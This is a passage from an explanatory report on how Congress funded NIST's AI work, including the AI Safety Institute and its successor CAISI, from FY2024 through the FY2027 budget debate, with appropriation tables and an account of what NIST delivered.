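On 6 March, three days before the signing, the Washington Post published an article about the state of NIST's campuses. According to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation, more than a dozen current and former employees, officials and others told the Post about black mould, leaks, power cuts and thin staffing. A former division chief recalled putting a tarpaulin over a microscope when rain was forecast, and a former acting director described buckets under a leaking roof. Both had left in 2018, but outside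 experts had reached similar conclusions more recently. The National Academies had found that the condition of the buildings was harming NIST's work (Blatt, 2023, *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission*). A second panel said that the physics laboratories in Boulder, Colorado, needed hundreds of millions of dollars for repairs and modernisation (Taylor, 2024, *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST's Physics Labs, Panel Finds*).

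The connection between the buildings and AI is less clear. The White House replied that NIST did none of its AI work in the facilities the Post had described, and that the administration had met every milestone in the executive order so far. A leaking roof is a serious problem for measuring atoms, but less so for writing guidance on generative AI. Staff and computing power probably mattered more to the AI programme. The Post also reported that Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources to the institute and that Microsoft was offering engineering teams. Some people in the field worried that such help would give large companies too much influence over the body meant to test their products.

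One could also argue that the cut was modest. A Senate Republican aide told FedScoop that NIST's laboratories had received a large increase in FY2023 and would still have more money than in FY2022. The House committee staff member replied, in effect, that Congress had never before cut the account's programme funding. Republicans generally defended the totals as the result of spending caps both parties had accepted in June 2023. MeriTalk quoted Kay Granger, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, on the need for "targeted cuts to wasteful non-defense programs".

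Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that the funding levels disappointed him but that the fiscal situation required difficult decisions. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of handing the country's competitive edge to China. She and Stevens had both signed the February letter asking for the additional $10 million.

At a hearing in May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the committee that the cuts had forced NIST to "stop hiring and filling gaps" (FedScoop, *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*, 2024). Locascio's examples were a standards programme, new standards for electric vehicles, and clinical and biological standards. On AI, Locascio said that NIST was on target to meet all the deadlines in the executive order, but that without more money it would be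 "very, very tough" for the institute to continue writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research. This fits the March prediction by the committee's staff member that NIST would protect its AI work and other programmes would absorb much of the cut.

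## What followed from the money and the directives, 2024 to 2026

NIST paid for the AI Safety Institute from its existing laboratory budget. In slides for NIST's outside advisers in June 2024, Christopher Szakal of NIST described a plan to reprogram up to $10 million of the $857 million in core funding. That $857 million also had to cover work well outside AI. Locascio (2024) began written testimony to the House Science Committee that May with secure home routers, the encryption of credit card numbers and the atomic clock used to timestamp stock trades accurately.

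### How much of the $10 million NIST spent

It is less clear how much of the $10 million NIST spent in FY2024, or on what. The June slides give only the maximum. The AI figures in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* are much more detailed, but they start with FY2025. They put the institute's existing base at $11 million, so it probably grew to about the size Congress had allowed. It may not have reached that size in FY2024, because less than seven months of the fiscal year remained when the act became law.

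The institute also had funding from outside NIST's appropriation. In July 2024 it won support from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government-wide fund for upgrading federal computer systems, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (2024). The General Services Administration, which runs the fund, transferred $4.3 million to NIST's laboratory account in FY2025 for IT modernisation. This may be part or all of the award, but NIST's submission does not link the transfer to the institute.

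Other laboratory programmes seem to have suffered more than AI. NIST froze hiring and let go of students and postdoctoral researchers in the standards work that Locascio named at the May 2024 hearing, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the cut also caused "major operational challenges" for NIST's AI work. That is plausible, since AI staff rely on the same buildings and support services as everyone else. But the memo's figure of over 10 percent for the cut includes the fall in earmarks for other institutions, and Locascio had told Congress that NIST was meeting its AI deadlines.

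### What NIST delivered

NIST produced work that fits most of the Senate instructions still in force after March 2024. In several cases the executive order had already required the same work, usually with a deadline.

| Senate instruction | NIST's closest work | Did the executive order also require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue developing a risk management framework | Generative AI Profile, drafted by April 2024 and final in July 2024 | Yes |
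| Produce standards, metrics and tools | GenAI Challenge, April 2024; Dioptra testing software, July 2024 | Partly |
| Do more on international standards | Plan for global engagement on AI standards, drafted by April 2024 | Yes |
| Improve the Facial Recognition Vendor Test | Separate tests for recognising faces and for analysing them, from 2023 | No |

The Generative AI Profile is the companion to the AI RMF that the executive order had called for. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions for each under the framework's four functions. Work on the Profile was well under way before the Senate's request to continue the framework process took effect. In a timeline for its advisers, NIST dated the start of its public working group on generative AI to June 2023, a month before the Senate report and four months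 before the executive order. NIST asked the public for information in December 2023 and had a draft ready about seven weeks after the FY2024 act became law. The executive order set a deadline for the work, and the Senate's request added at most some political support.

The tools match the Senate instruction slightly better. In the GenAI Challenge, some teams build systems that generate content, others build systems that try to detect it, and NIST scores both. Dioptra is software for measuring how much an attack reduces an AI model's accuracy. Both help people test and compare systems, which the senators had asked for. However, the executive order also directed NIST to develop benchmarks and help provide testing environments, and the Senate instruction was so broad that almost any measurement project would have satisfied it.

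Two changes to NIST's facial recognition testing are not good evidence that it acted on the Senate's list of improvements. The Senate's influence should be easiest to identify in this area, because the executive order did not set NIST a similar task. But NIST made the first change in 2023, before the FY2024 act, when it divided the old vendor test in two. One part covers recognising people, and the other covers analysing faces, for example to judge image quality or estimate age. The second change came in May 2024, when NIST published its first results on age estimation software, but the request for work on age estimation came from the House text, not the Senate's.

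### FY2025: a request for $50 million and a flat budget

In March 2024, the month the FY2024 act became law, the administration requested $50 million for the institute in FY2025, according to WTTL's *FY 25 budget requests released*. This was five times what Congress had just allowed. Axios reported that NIST wanted $47.5 million more for AI research overall, so nearly all of the institute's $50 million would probably have been new money. House Republicans were planning a 6 percent cut to NIST.

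Both committees wrote reports on their FY2025 bills, but Congress finished neither bill. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the year, which kept core laboratory funding at $857.2 million. The loss of earmarks shrank the laboratory account as a whole by more than a fifth but did not cut NIST's own programmes. NIST planned to invest $18 million of the flat budget in AI and quantum science, but the institute did not get the large increase.

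The institute's purpose was also changing. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the presidential mandate for many of the tasks that the FY2024 AI money was meant to cover. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for the centre:

- the spread of AI through the US economy
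- international conditions that favour American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

Testing of advanced models continued after the name change. NIST's FY2027 submission describes CAISI as leading US tests of commercial AI systems, including tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats.

### NIST's AI budget in dollars

The FY2027 submission also gives the dollar figures that were missing from the debate over the Senate report. NIST used to group most of its research under a heading for laboratory programmes, as in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For FY2027 it divided the work by subject and gave AI its own line.

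| NIST's AI work | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, $ millions | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Obligations, $ millions | 38.2 | 70.0 (planned) | 73.0 (planned) |
| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |

The FY2025 appropriation was a little over half of the $93.7 million Congress had authorised for that year in the 2020 act, but more than three times the $15 million minimum the House committee had proposed for FY2024. That minimum would have been easy to meet, unless NIST now counts much more work as AI.

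NIST obligated, or legally committed, only three-quarters of its AI money in FY2025, compared with 97 percent for quantum science and 98 percent for biotechnology. It appears to have carried most of the remainder into FY2026, which would explain why planned obligations for that year exceed the appropriation. NIST does not explain the delay. Congress settled the FY2025 budget almost six months late, and the Commerce Department, the White House budget office and Congress then had to review NIST's spending plan. NIST also had the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff for its 81 AI positions. In FY2025, at least, a larger appropriation alone would not have produced more AI work.

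### FY2026: a minimum of $55 million

For FY2026, the new administration requested $707.2 million for NIST's laboratories, $150 million (17.5 percent) less than in FY2025. It sought a similar cut across the whole CJS bill, 17.9 percent according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, accompanied by *Senate Report 119-44*, offered $1.605 billion for NIST, including about $1 billion for research. The final act, which the President signed on 23 January 2026, provided $1.847 billion. In its summary of the final bill, the committee welcomed $1.25 billion for research in fields such as AI and said the bill rejected the $150 million cut. This summary has the same problem as the committee's July 2023 summary. Almost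 a third of the $1.25 billion was for earmarks, and core laboratory funding fell by $13.3 million, or 1.5 percent.

| STRS, $ millions | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | 1,080.0 | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |
| Earmarks | 222.8 | 0.0 | 405.3 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Core laboratory funding | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

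In the FY2026 explanatory statement, negotiators provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement science. They allowed up to $10 million for CAISI to expand that work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The $55 million minimum was a dollar figure that Congress could check, whereas the FY2024 minimum referred to an unstated FY2023 level.

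Most of the $55 million was for existing work. NIST's AI line was already $51.0 million in FY2025, so the new minimum required an increase of at most $4 million, and NIST added $5 million. Because core funding was falling, it had to take the increase from elsewhere in its laboratories, as it had for the institute in 2024. Quantum science gained $28.0 million and biotechnology gained $16.3 million. The largest cut was to the basic measurement work that NIST calls core metrology and measurement services, which fell from $388.8 million to $332.0 million.

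CAISI's maximum was $10 million, the same amount Congress had set for the institute two years earlier. NIST's figure for the centre's base is slightly higher, at $11 million, but the negotiators may have meant the $10 million only for the expansion, and a maximum in an explanatory statement is not a legal limit. In March 2026, two months after the act became law, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan, according to Gates and Szakal.

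### FY2027: more for CAISI, less for the laboratories

For FY2027, the administration proposed cutting core laboratory funding by another $114.7 million while raising AI funding to $73.0 million. AI was the only laboratory programme it wanted to expand. Quantum science would lose 32 percent and biotechnology 35 percent relative to their inflation-adjusted budgets.

The whole AI increase was for CAISI, whose budget would rise from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. NIST wanted 34 new positions, some for specialists in offensive hacking. It expected to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 instead of four. Pay and benefits would take less than a third of the increase in the first year. Much of the rest would go to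 research contracts, other services, communications and equipment.

In June 2026 Gates and Szakal gave CAISI's proposed budget as $28 million. This probably differs from the submission's figure because the submission measures the increase for AI from an inflation-adjusted base of $56.9 million, while the June slides appear to measure it from the $56.0 million that NIST had received.

The House subcommittee approved its bill by 8 votes to 6 on 30 April. AIP reported that its cuts to several science agencies were far smaller than those the White House wanted. That is true of NIST as a whole, mainly because the House kept $175 million for a manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to end and added $274.6 million in earmarks, but the bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the administration had asked for. Democrats on the House Appropriations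 Committee put the laboratories' cut from FY2026 at $119 million. If NIST gave AI the full $73.0 million from that budget, the other laboratory programmes would share about $652 million, compared with $788 million in FY2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. As in 2022, this was a draft that the full committee had not approved. A summary, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the agency should support, but includes no amount for CAISI. The total is about 40 percent below FY2026. The loss to NIST's own programmes depends on how much of the total is earmarked, which the summary does not show. NIST received $1.18 billion excluding earmarks in FY2026, so the cut could be modest if nearly all of the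 new total is for the agency itself.

Members of Congress have also drafted bills that would write CAISI into law. A statute would make it harder for a later Commerce Secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, but it would not by itself provide money, as NIST found with the sums authorised in 2020.

NIST is operating under another continuing resolution, which the House passed on 1 September 2026 and which runs to 11 December (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). Mike Rounds, one of the four senators who had asked for the institute's first $10 million, said in November that nobody was talking about finishing the full bills, and he expected another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). *Congress Faces Crunch Time for Government Funding* (Political Wire, 2026)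 reported that Congress had still not replaced the resolution as of 7 December. Some lawmakers wanted to attach the funding to the annual defence bill, but House conservatives opposed this. Another stopgap would probably keep NIST near its FY2026 budget, sparing the laboratories the proposed cuts for a few more months and delaying the expansion of CAISI.
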